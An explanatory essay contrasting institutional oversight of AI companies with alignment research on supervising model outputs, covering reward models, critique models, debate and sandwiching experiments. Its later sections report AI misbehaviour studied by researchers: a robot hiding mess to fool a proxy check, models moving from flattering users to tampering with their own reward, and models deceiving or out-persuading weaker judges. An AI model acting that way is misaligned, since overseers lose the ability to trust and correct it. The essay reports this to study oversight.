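# Two meanings of oversight in AI governance and alignment research

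## What are the two meanings of oversight?

In writing about AI, the word *oversight* has two main meanings. In law and public policy, it usually means institutional oversight, in which institutions hold organisations to account, as when a regulator inspects a company, a legislature questions a minister, or a court hears a complaint against an agency. In AI alignment, the research field that studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, it means technical oversight, in which people, often with help from other models, judge what a model produces in order to correct or stop the model.

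"Oversight" can mean supervising institutions or supervising AI systems, and knowing whether a writer works in policy or research doesn't always settle which is meant. Several laws, including the European Union's AI Act, use the second meaning when they require "human oversight", which is a person watching an AI system in use who can overrule it. So a reader who learns only that a product is "subject to oversight" doesn't know what kind it receives. The phrase could mean that an inspector can fine the manufacturer, that an employee checks the outputs before they go out, or that contractors scored the model's answers during training.

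### Five questions

Institutional oversight is scrutiny of an organisation by a regulator, legislature, court, board or auditor that can demand information and impose consequences. A newspaper's investigation of a company does not qualify, because the company can decline to answer and the newspaper cannot fine it. Technical oversight is judging a model's outputs or behaviour, in training or in use, to correct or stop the model. Five questions distinguish the two.

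| | Institutional oversight | Technical oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | A regulator, legislature, court, board or auditor | Raters, engineers, an assigned member of staff, or another model working for them |
| What do they watch? | An organisation: its decisions, records and conduct | A model or a system built on it: its outputs and behaviour |
| When? | Before a launch, at intervals, or after something has gone wrong | During training, or while the system runs |
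| With what power? | To demand documents, order changes, fine, or forbid | To change what the model learns, override an output, or switch the system off |
| What counts as failure? | The organisation does wrong and nobody makes it answer | A bad output passes for a good one, or nobody can stop it in time |

The last row matters most because one kind of oversight can succeed completely while the other fails. For example, a lender might want to reject applicants from one ethnic group and train a model to do it. The engineers check the model's outputs carefully and find that it does what the lender asked. Their technical oversight has worked, and only someone with power over the lender can put this right. In the opposite case, a company might have honest managers, complete records and an attentive regulator, but a model whose work no one there can judge. Inspecting the company more often would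 not help much with that.

### Policy texts use both senses

UN Secretary-General António Guterres used "oversight" in both senses in 2026. In February he asked for "meaningful human oversight in every high-stakes decision", giving justice, healthcare and credit as examples, according to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). Here oversight means a person reviewing decisions. In November he told the Security Council that an international framework for AI risk needed "credible and independent oversight". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he added that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account". This is the institutional sense, because the makers are organisations.

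A phrase from the day before is harder to classify. At a summit in Barbados, Guterres listed the parts of a common foundation for AI safety, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) gives one of them as "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". Grammatically, the object of oversight is a model, but "independent" implies an overseer outside the company, and outside bodies generally test a model to gain some influence over its developer. The testing is technical work that serves an institutional purpose. Many real arrangements are like this, and the five questions are more useful for describing them than a label because they allow a mixed answer.

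In February, Guterres asked for "clear accountability" separately from human oversight, which suggests he knew that human oversight does not ensure accountability.

Government bodies also use "oversight" the way alignment researchers do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. It defines oversight as "tracking what agents do while in use" and working out what happened after an incident. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.) The definition does not mention regulators. The paper describes one common tool, a second language model that reads an agent's actions and can block them before they do harm.

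Researchers do not entirely agree among themselves either about what oversight means. In her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of the research group Transluce asks what exactly about an AI system people want to oversee. Scalable oversight means supervising models whose output is too plentiful or too difficult for people to judge unaided. Researchers in this area have traditionally studied whether training makes a model match human judgments or do its tasks accurately. Schwettmann also wants to oversee the whole system as it operates in the world, and to measure continually how close it is to failing. Both are technical oversight, but they happen at different times and need different tools.

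### Reviewers and raters

Human oversight, in the legal sense, means that an assigned person, the reviewer, monitors an AI system in use and can disregard, override or stop it. The two main roles for a reviewer are *human in the loop*, who takes part in every decision, and *human on the loop*, who watches and can step in.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The simplest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. A computer with a person in the loop acts only once they approve, so if they do nothing, no decision is made. With a person on the loop, the computer's decision stands unless they veto it within a short time. The European Union's ethics guidelines have a further category, which In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* summarises as "human-in-command",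 meaning high-level supervision by someone who decides when and how to use the system at all.

People use these phrases loosely, sometimes applying the same one to both training a model and using it. Baum and Laux point out that "human in the loop" covers both a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation and an annotator who repeatedly labels training examples that a learning system selects because its predictions for them are least certain. The annotator supplies a *training signal*, meaning the ratings, rewards or corrections from which a model learns. People who rate a chatbot's answers during training also supply one.

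The two jobs differ in what they change. When the manager overrides a recommendation, one applicant gets an interview and the model stays the same. The annotator's correction helps no applicant that day, but it changes the model and therefore how it treats people later. Mistakes have similarly different effects. An inattentive reviewer lets a bad decision through, whereas a rater who consistently misses the same kind of error can train the model to make it.

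The two can overlap, since an organisation may save its reviewers' corrections and train the next version of the model on them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include this overlap in their account of human oversight, which has at least three layers. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. A system designer notices that the model's performance is drifting over many patients and retrains it. A hospital compliance officer, working from patient reports, can insist on retraining. Gaube and colleagues stress that these layers are roles, so one person may hold several.

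That is a sensible way to design a hospital's procedures, but it is rather broad as a definition because it includes the compliance officer, whose role is close to an auditor's. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the term, in its narrower sense, usually refers to people overseeing systems at run time, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists human oversight and institutional oversight separately. The narrow sense is better for reading laws because it distinguishes the reviewer from both the rater who shapes the model and the inspector who visits the hospital.

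Someone with the title of reviewer is not necessarily an effective overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adopts from earlier work four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: causal power (being able to change the outcome), epistemic access (knowing enough about what is going on), self-control (staying in command of their own actions), and fitting intentions (wanting the right thing).

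The best-known threat to human oversight is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A slower loss of expertise may lie behind it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that checking takes expertise, that expertise comes from practice, and that the system now does the work that gave people that practice. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The example isn't empirical evidence, but the mechanism is plausible and would affect even a conscientious reviewer.

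### A benefits office

A reviewer and an auditor cannot replace each other. Suppose a benefits office uses a system that makes 10,000 automated decisions a month, and 200 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks the decisions before they take effect and catches half of the errors, so the other 100 wrong decisions go out to claimants.

An auditor from outside the office now draws 200 of the finished decisions at random. One finished decision in a hundred is wrong, so the auditor expects to find 2 errors. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the auditor has about an 87% chance of finding at least one error.

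The reviewer has corrected 100 wrong decisions. The auditor finds 2 on average, and even if the office corrects both, 98 claimants still have the wrong decision. The audit is therefore close to useless for helping individual people.

The auditor learns about the office as a whole. The reviewer knows only about the errors he or she caught, so an office that relied on the reviewer's tally would believe it had dealt with every error. The auditor's sample shows that it hasn't. The sample is much better evidence that the office has a problem than of how big the problem is, because 2 errors in 200 is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

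If automation bias sets in and the reviewer catches only 20 of the 200 errors, the number of wrong decisions going out rises to 180, and the auditor's chance of finding at least one rises to about 97%. The audit can therefore detect the reviewer's decline as well as the system's faults, which more reviewing by the same person would not do.

Neither of them has changed the system, so it will make another 200 mistakes next month. Over a year, even the better reviewer will miss 1,200 wrong decisions. To prevent these mistakes, somebody has to change the system, perhaps by training it on the reviewer's corrections. If the office doesn't want to spend the money, somebody with power over the office has to require it to.

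### When the confusion counts

Most ambiguous words do no damage because context makes their meaning clear. Anyone who claims that "oversight" has misled somebody should show that a text blurs its two senses, that somebody relied on one kind of oversight as if it supplied the other, and that this led to a consequence, such as a missing safeguard, money spent in the wrong place, or harm that went unnoticed.

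The Guterres speeches fail the second condition, and arguably the first. Relying on either kind of oversight can lead people to leave out the other. A legislature might leave out inspections because a law already promises "oversight" by reviewers. A hospital might assign nobody to watch a diagnostic tool because a regulator oversees the company that sells it.

There is some reason to take the possibility seriously. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terminology from a legal research organisation, observes that courts in many jurisdictions read statutory terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts had in mind. The review also describes "governance misspecification", in which a law depends on a term that proves a poor proxy for the law's purpose. One of its examples is the American export controls of the 1990s, which initially defined a "high-performance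 computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. That definition was clear but went out of date, so the example shows that a badly chosen term can spoil a law, but not that a term with two meanings has done so.

Other explanations will often fit the same facts. In the benefits office example, the legislature might have dropped a clause providing for outside audits, kept the reviewer, and let a year of errors pile up. If members thought "the office shall ensure oversight" included outside inspection, the word's ambiguity caused their mistake. But they may have understood the difference and expected the reviewer to catch nearly everything, which would be a mistake about how well people perform a task. Gaube and colleagues give a similar warning that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of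 control, in which people carry the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm.

Another possible explanation is that members decided not to pay for auditors, who are expensive. Companies can have similar motives. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that excluding systems with a human role from a regulation gave people an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without being any more explicit. Anyone who makes that claim to escape a rule has understood the rule. Members who wanted audits may also have given them up to get the rest of the bill passed.

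One way to check whether the word *oversight* led the legislature to drop the audits is to replace it with a plainer phrase. If the bill had said that "a member of staff will check individual decisions", a legislature that was saving money, striking a deal or trusting the reviewer too much would probably still have dropped them. The word is to blame only if the plainer wording would have changed the vote. The text of the law will rarely be enough to show this, so finding out takes drafting records, debates or testimony from the people involved.

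## How do institutions oversee the makers and users of AI?

In the benefits office, an auditor could find wrong decisions, but only somebody with power over the office could make it fix the system. To use that kind of power, an institution first needs a mandate, which is the legal right to look into an organisation's affairs. It then needs access to information about what the organisation does, a standard to judge that conduct by, and a sanction to impose if the organisation falls short.

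The US Congress has all four, although it mostly oversees government agencies and leaves them to oversee companies. *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021), a guide for people who work in Congress, explains that the mandate follows from the power to make laws, although the Constitution never explicitly grants a power of oversight. Committees get information by holding hearings and issuing subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. The standard is what Congress meant its laws to achieve. Congress can impose sanctions by cutting an agency's budget, overturning its regulations or impeaching its officials.

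Presidents and Congress have argued from the start about what information the executive may withhold, and they still do. After a coalition of American Indian tribes defeated a US force under General Arthur St. Clair in 1791, a House committee asked the administration for testimony and documents. President Washington cooperated, but he concluded that the executive ought to refuse papers whose disclosure would injure the public.

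An American reporting rule for AI had the first two steps but little of the others. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the rule. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful models with both civilian and military uses. The companies had to report on training, on who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The mandate came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". But the order set no standard for the red-team results, so a company could report alarming results and still comply in full. The requirement also lasted only as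 long as the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The same four steps apply to organisations that use AI. The scholar Ben Green has proposed a standard that public agencies would have to meet before adopting an algorithm.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

An institution can look for problems itself or arrange for other people to report them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations. Wilhelm and colleagues give the annual hearings on agency budgets as an example. With fire alarms, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do, complain, and seek a remedy. In 2014, for example, Congress investigated the Veterans Health Administration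 and passed a law after news outlets and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for its care.

In a police patrol for AI, a regulator might pick some of the hospitals that use a diagnostic tool each year and check their records. The 2023 reporting rule was similar, since companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" whether or not anyone had complained. A fire alarm might be a rule requiring that rejected loan applicants be told that a model scored them and be given somewhere to complain.

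Fire-alarm oversight requires Congress to do more than wait for complaints. Magazinnik explains in *The Bureaucracy*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that Congress also has to give people access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer this system because they want to be re-elected. When legislators patrol, they spend time on things that no voter has complained about, whereas fire alarms alert them to problems that voters care about, and interest groups do the monitoring. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies are highly accountable to Congress, even if Congress does little patrolling.

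That conclusion depends on somebody noticing the problem, which is harder with AI. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision. Even an applicant who does know can't tell whether the software rejects similar people more often, because finding out takes records of many decisions. Telling people about the software solves the first problem but not the second, so patrols are well suited to detecting discrimination by a model.

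The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and finds that the duty to report would probably not apply. Hugging Face isn't "critical infrastructure" under EU law, and nothing public points to a serious enough infringement of fundamental rights. Harm to property would count, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the incident damaged none. The European Commission has recognised that the definition of a serious incident fits AI systems better than frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

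Magazinnik also cites an objection by the political scientist Rachel Potter, who thinks McCubbins and Schwartz portray the relationship between Congress and agencies as more hierarchical than it is. Agencies respond to the procedures that Congress imposes and can write rules that favour themselves. An AI company has much the same advantage when it designs the tests whose results it must report.

### What boards can do

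A company's board of directors is supposed to oversee it from within. In *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight* (2017), Cullen and Brennan found that earlier writers often used those three words interchangeably. The paper distinguishes them by whether someone observes managers directly and whether that person can act directly on what they see.

| | No direct action | Direct action |
|---|---|---|
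| **Direct observation** | Monitoring | Control |
| **Indirect observation** | Oversight | Shareholder activism |

A boss monitors an employee by reviewing their work and exercises control by dismissing them. In this scheme, an overseer watches from further away and has to persuade somebody else to act.

Cullen and Brennan interviewed 21 directors of investment funds. Seven worked for the firms that sell the funds, and the other 14 were non-executive directors, who don't run the funds day to day. The firm that sells a fund designs it, chooses its directors and usually employs the people who manage the investments. The fund typically has no employees. Its board ratifies decisions the firm has already made, and none of the directors used the word "control" to describe their own role. Nine of the 14 non-executive directors held more than 20 directorships each. Cullen and Brennan conclude that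 these boards can carry out oversight, but not monitoring or control.

The AI researchers Manheim and Homewood (2025) stretch this finding in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, citing the study as showing that boards of directors cannot do all three jobs. Cullen and Brennan contrast fund boards with the boards of ordinary listed companies, and they extend the result only to boards that have legal responsibility but little power, such as those of subsidiaries and state-owned companies. One of their examples is the London subsidiary of the bank Lehman Brothers, which sent its spare cash to New York every evening. When its directors learned in September 2008 that the parent was about to file for bankruptcy, the subsidiary no longer had the money to keep operating.

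So the study leaves open whether an AI company's board is powerless, but it suggests checking who appoints the directors, where they get their information, and whether they can dismiss the chief executive. The same questions apply to a board committee on safety, such as OpenAI's. Directors who can only watch and ask questions have oversight in Cullen and Brennan's sense, but they lack the power to impose consequences, which institutional oversight requires.

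### Who would be overseen, and by what power?

In May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said he wanted to "hold accountable those new technologies" (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). All his proposals applied to companies, which would have to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access, and pay for harm. The senators could question witnesses under oath, but most of the standards and sanctions would have to come from new laws, since this was the first of several hearings "intended to write the rules of AI".

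The witnesses disagreed about whom those laws should cover. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reports that he wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies developing the largest models. Under his plan, a bank would not need a licence to use a modest model for rejecting loan applicants. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted to regulate particular uses instead, with the strictest rules for the riskiest. Her plan would let a laboratory train a very powerful model without asking anyone, as long as nobody had yet put it to a risky use.

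The scientist Gary Marcus asked for a Cabinet-level AI organisation and for independent scientists to test systems before wide release. Four senators at the hearing, from both parties, supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

In a memorandum, the Institute for Law & AI examines how much the government could do without new laws. It defines "AI Oversight" as a system for tracking and licensing both the hardware used to make frontier models and the creation of those models, and for licensing their distribution. This would cover chip suppliers as well as AI developers. The Institute's short answer is that existing powers are not enough, but it identifies several that could do part of the job.

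The American government can use export controls to oversee the makers of AI. In 2024 American companies already needed a licence to export advanced chips to China. The controls generally don't apply to software that anyone can freely obtain, so they could stop a shipment of chips but not the publication of a model. The Defense Production Act might let the government go further by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions. The memorandum calls this use of the Act unlikely and more aggressive than any before it. The government had not used its power to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

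Any such system could also be challenged in court, so courts can oversee the regulator as well as the companies. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines possible challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, including claims that an approval system denies developers due process.

In November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight, apparently of the companies that make AI. A Secretary-General can't regulate companies, so governments would have to agree on what the overseer could demand and what would happen to a company that refused. At the Senate hearing, Senator Richard Durbin had asked Marcus how an international body could get that kind of authority, and Marcus said it was probably "over my pay grade". Altman thought the United States could use its power over the chip supply chain and the leading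 companies to set standards that other countries would adopt. That is a plausible source of power, but it would make the overseer's independence harder to defend.

### How institutional oversight fails

Many oversight failures start with a lack of information. The Commerce Department bureau that surveys industries important to defence had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI's memorandum. Marcus told the senators that outsiders didn't know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. This makes test results hard to interpret, because a model may do well on questions it has already seen. The fund directors whom Cullen and Brennan interviewed relied on information from the people they were overseeing.

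Even an institution with all the documents may lack the expertise to understand them. Manheim and Homewood argue that overseers need to know a system's inputs, outputs and design, and how it responds when conditions change. Durbin doubted that Congress could respond "quickly and with enough expertise". Political scientists have long disagreed about how much this matters. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe one group of scholars who assume that expert officials will mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up, and another group who trust oversight. Regulators can narrow the gap in expertise by hiring people from AI companies, but won't close it entirely if, as Marcus said, even the makers don't fully understand how their systems work.

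Hiring from the industry can also contribute to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery. The firms in Cullen and Brennan's study choose the fund's directors and supply much of what they know, which may be enough. At the Senate hearing, Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. The companies asking for regulation may have been sincere, but a licence can also protect a company from smaller competitors that can't afford one. Their requests are weak evidence of capture, and a better test would be who wrote the licence conditions.

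Institutions also often act late. Fire-alarm oversight usually begins after someone has been harmed, and LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarises a study by Elaine Kamarck that finds Congress less and less willing to patrol. Durbin said that the abuse of children on social media had gone almost two decades without his committee's attention. He also said that the founders meant the Senate to slow things down and take a harder look. Moving slowly is a reasonable way to avoid bad laws, but it suits some AI problems poorly. A regulator can order a bank to stop using a model, but once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can collect all the copies.

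### Evidence about models

To judge a company, an institution often needs to know how well the company's model works. At the hearing, Blumenthal mentioned a test of face recognition systems by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The test produces a scorecard of what each system can do and where it goes wrong. A city council could use the scorecard to decide whether its police may buy a system. The agency does not check each match that the police make, so an officer still has to decide whether a match is correct.

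Red-team results can serve both kinds of oversight. Suppose testers get a model to give instructions for making a weapon. The company's engineers can use the transcript to retrain the model, and a regulator can use it to decide whether the company should have released the model and whether its managers knew about the problem when they released it.

A regulator may also look at individual outputs, as the benefits auditor did with 200 decisions, but it does so to find out whether the organisation's own checks work. Manheim and Homewood note that overseeing an organisation includes making sure its internal controls are well designed and working. For an AI company, this could mean asking how many outputs its staff check, what they miss, and what the company does about the mistakes. Outside evaluators now work inside some AI companies, and they are better placed to ask these questions than an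 official who reads a report once a year.

All of this assumes that somebody can tell a good output from a bad one.

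## How do alignment researchers supervise what a model produces?

The main problem in technical oversight is telling good outputs from bad ones. Alignment researchers call the study of this problem scalable oversight, and they have defined the term in two ways.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines scalable oversight as the problem of training a system well when people have time to judge only a small part of what it does. Its example is a robot that learns to clean an office. The designers want a result that would satisfy a user who inspected the office closely for a few hours, but the robot may need thousands of attempts to learn, and nobody can spend hours checking each one. The designers therefore use quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and a robot that learns from those may hide the mess under the rug.

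*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Raters may lack the expertise to check such a system's work, as well as the time. A rater who isn't a mathematician could study a model's long mathematical proof for a year and still miss a mistake in it.

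### From cost to difficulty

With enough money, people could solve the cleaning robot's problem by inspecting every attempt in detail. If each inspection takes 3 hours, inspecting 10,000 attempts would take 30,000 hours. Amodei and colleagues wanted to get nearly the same result from a "limited oversight budget". They proposed that people inspect a small share of the attempts in detail (1% would take 300 hours) and that the robot learn which easily observed signals predict the inspectors' score. For example, it might learn that a clean-looking floor usually means a good score. If the robot hid the mess, a clean-looking floor would no longer predict a good score, so a robot trained this way should avoid doing that. In one version, the robot can also ask for an inspection when it would learn the most from one.

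All of this depends on the detailed inspections being right. If the inspectors can't tell good work from bad, more inspections produce more wrong scores. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that for an AI with general intelligence, scalable oversight becomes a matter of safety rather than data efficiency or human effort, because at some point people won't be able to tell whether the system is acting in their interest or deceiving them.

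*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists two problems with human supervision, the high cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex work such as large programs or summaries of whole books. In one afternoon, a coding agent can write more code than its users have time to read, including some they wouldn't understand. Hiring more people would help with the amount of code, but they would still need help evaluating the parts that are too difficult for them.

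### Learning from human ratings

People can supervise some tasks by demonstrating them, as when they label pictures for an image classifier. When they can't demonstrate a task, they can often still recognise good work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. Few people could work out how to move the robot's joints, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

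Developers can use human judgements of a model's outputs to train it, with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters choose the better of two outputs, over many pairs. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model greatly reduces the human work needed for supervision, because it can score millions of outputs after learning from far fewer human judgements. It doesn't make difficult outputs easier to judge, since it also learns the raters' mistakes, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Training on these mistakes may also lead to worse behaviour. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models can go from simple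 ways of exploiting a faulty training signal, such as flattering the user, to tampering with their own reward.

### Critiques written by models

Researchers can help raters by giving them a second model that points out flaws. Suppose a model writes a program for an online shop, and the rater sees nothing wrong with it. A critic model then flags a possible bug in which a customer who cancels an order twice gets two refunds. The rater might never have thought of testing this, but can easily check it by running the program.

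Bowman and colleagues describe a family of methods in which people rate the main model's outputs with the help of a critique-writing assistant, and train the assistant in the same way. The methods rely on the assumption that recognising or criticising a correct answer is easier than producing one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call this assumption fundamental to using weaker models to align stronger ones.

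The assumption is safe for the double refund but less safe for a summary of a long novel. If the critic says that the summary leaves out the most important theme, a rater who hasn't read the novel can't tell whether the critic is right. A critic rewarded for convincing the rater could learn to invent flaws that sound serious. The rater could then ask for a critique of the critique and, as Irving and colleagues point out, for a critique of that one too.

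*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes two methods that avoid asking people to judge hard answers. Iterated amplification builds the training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, hoping the strong model will outperform the weaker one.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as the natural end of the chain of critiques. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true, useful information. Because one model wins only if the other loses, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

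"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two models, Alice and Bob, debating where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one model has no further argument that it predicts will change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because Alice would have won by naming a better one than Bali at the start.

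The method depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both models may be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

They also show in theory how much a weak judge could gain from a debate. Suppose Alice claims to know the number of primes up to a million, and Bob disputes her total. The judge can't count them, but can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 splits they are arguing about one number, and the judge tests it. Bob has a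 way to win if and only if Alice's total was wrong.

The general result uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on a question q after Alice has said x and Bob has replied y. Alice can win a debate of this length if there is some x for which H still favours her whatever y Bob chooses:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

More rounds of debate add more alternating choices, which lets the judge settle harder questions. A judge working alone can answer questions in P, the class of problems that computers can solve reasonably fast. If one model finds a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can answer questions in NP. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can answer any question in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies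 only and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" describes one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two agents competed to convince it of different answers by choosing which pixels to reveal. This raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the agents could only reveal real pixels, so they could not make up evidence, as people arguing about a holiday can.

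Debate is mainly a way to train models. After training, the model can answer the question without a debate. A judge in a debate therefore has the rater's job, although later experiments mostly measured whether the judge got each answer right, which is closer to the reviewer's job.

### Sandwiching

All of these methods are hard to test on the problem they are meant to solve, because if nobody can judge the model's work, nobody can tell whether the method helped. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this, which she called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check the results.

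Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor, along with a lot of outdated research and uninformed opinion. A group of people without medical training would try to get only good advice from it, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Doctors would then judge how well the group did. If a method works many times under these conditions, there is some reason to trust it on tasks where no experts exist.

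Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants chatted with an AI assistant to answer multiple-choice questions, 100 for each of two tasks. One task used MMLU, a set of questions mostly from school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each story question, not enough to read the whole story. The researchers used published answers in place of experts.

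| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers. They wrote in their notes that they did this by asking for separate facts before a conclusion, restarting the conversation to see whether the answer changed, and asking for quotations they could look up in the story.

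The results in the table should be read with caution. For each task, the researchers excluded one participant who had done better alone than the model, leaving only four people's results. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would not be possible for someone supervising a superior model. More worryingly, they were sometimes sure of wrong answers. On the exam questions where the group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

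### Does debate help the judge?

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on the same collection of stories. Only the debaters could read the story, so the judges had to rely on what the debaters told them. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the best models, argued for three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

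| Judge's accuracy | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much of the gap. The human judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and keep the one that another model found most convincing. This made judges more accurate, but doing the same with consultants made judges less accurate. This result is the most favourable to debate as a training method, since training also rewards whatever persuades the judge. It suggests that persuasive models are dangerous on their own and much less so when they face an equally persuasive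 opponent.

However, the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story. They could reason as well as anyone about the evidence they saw, and the software guaranteed that the quotations were real. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. But people who supervise a model that is better than they are at mathematics can see all the evidence and still not follow the argument.

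Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on this kind of problem. They used nine tasks of 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic and science. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and that model and three weaker ones judged. Debate again beat consultancy on every task. But when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering the question themselves. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, it did worse after a debate than without one.

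Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that beating consultancy is a low bar, because a consultant who is wrong half the time isn't much help. They learned more by letting the models choose which side to argue. A lone consultant chose the right answer on 84% of the questions that needed no source text or images. But judges were about as likely to agree with it when it was wrong as when it was right, so a training signal from those judges would have rewarded its mistakes. In debates, judges were much better at noticing that a model had chosen the wrong answer and slightly worse at accepting a right one, which is probably a good trade-off for training.

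None of these experiments with language models trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory predicts accurate supervision only after such training is complete. The results are therefore indirect evidence about debate as a training method. They also come from models far weaker than those of 2026.

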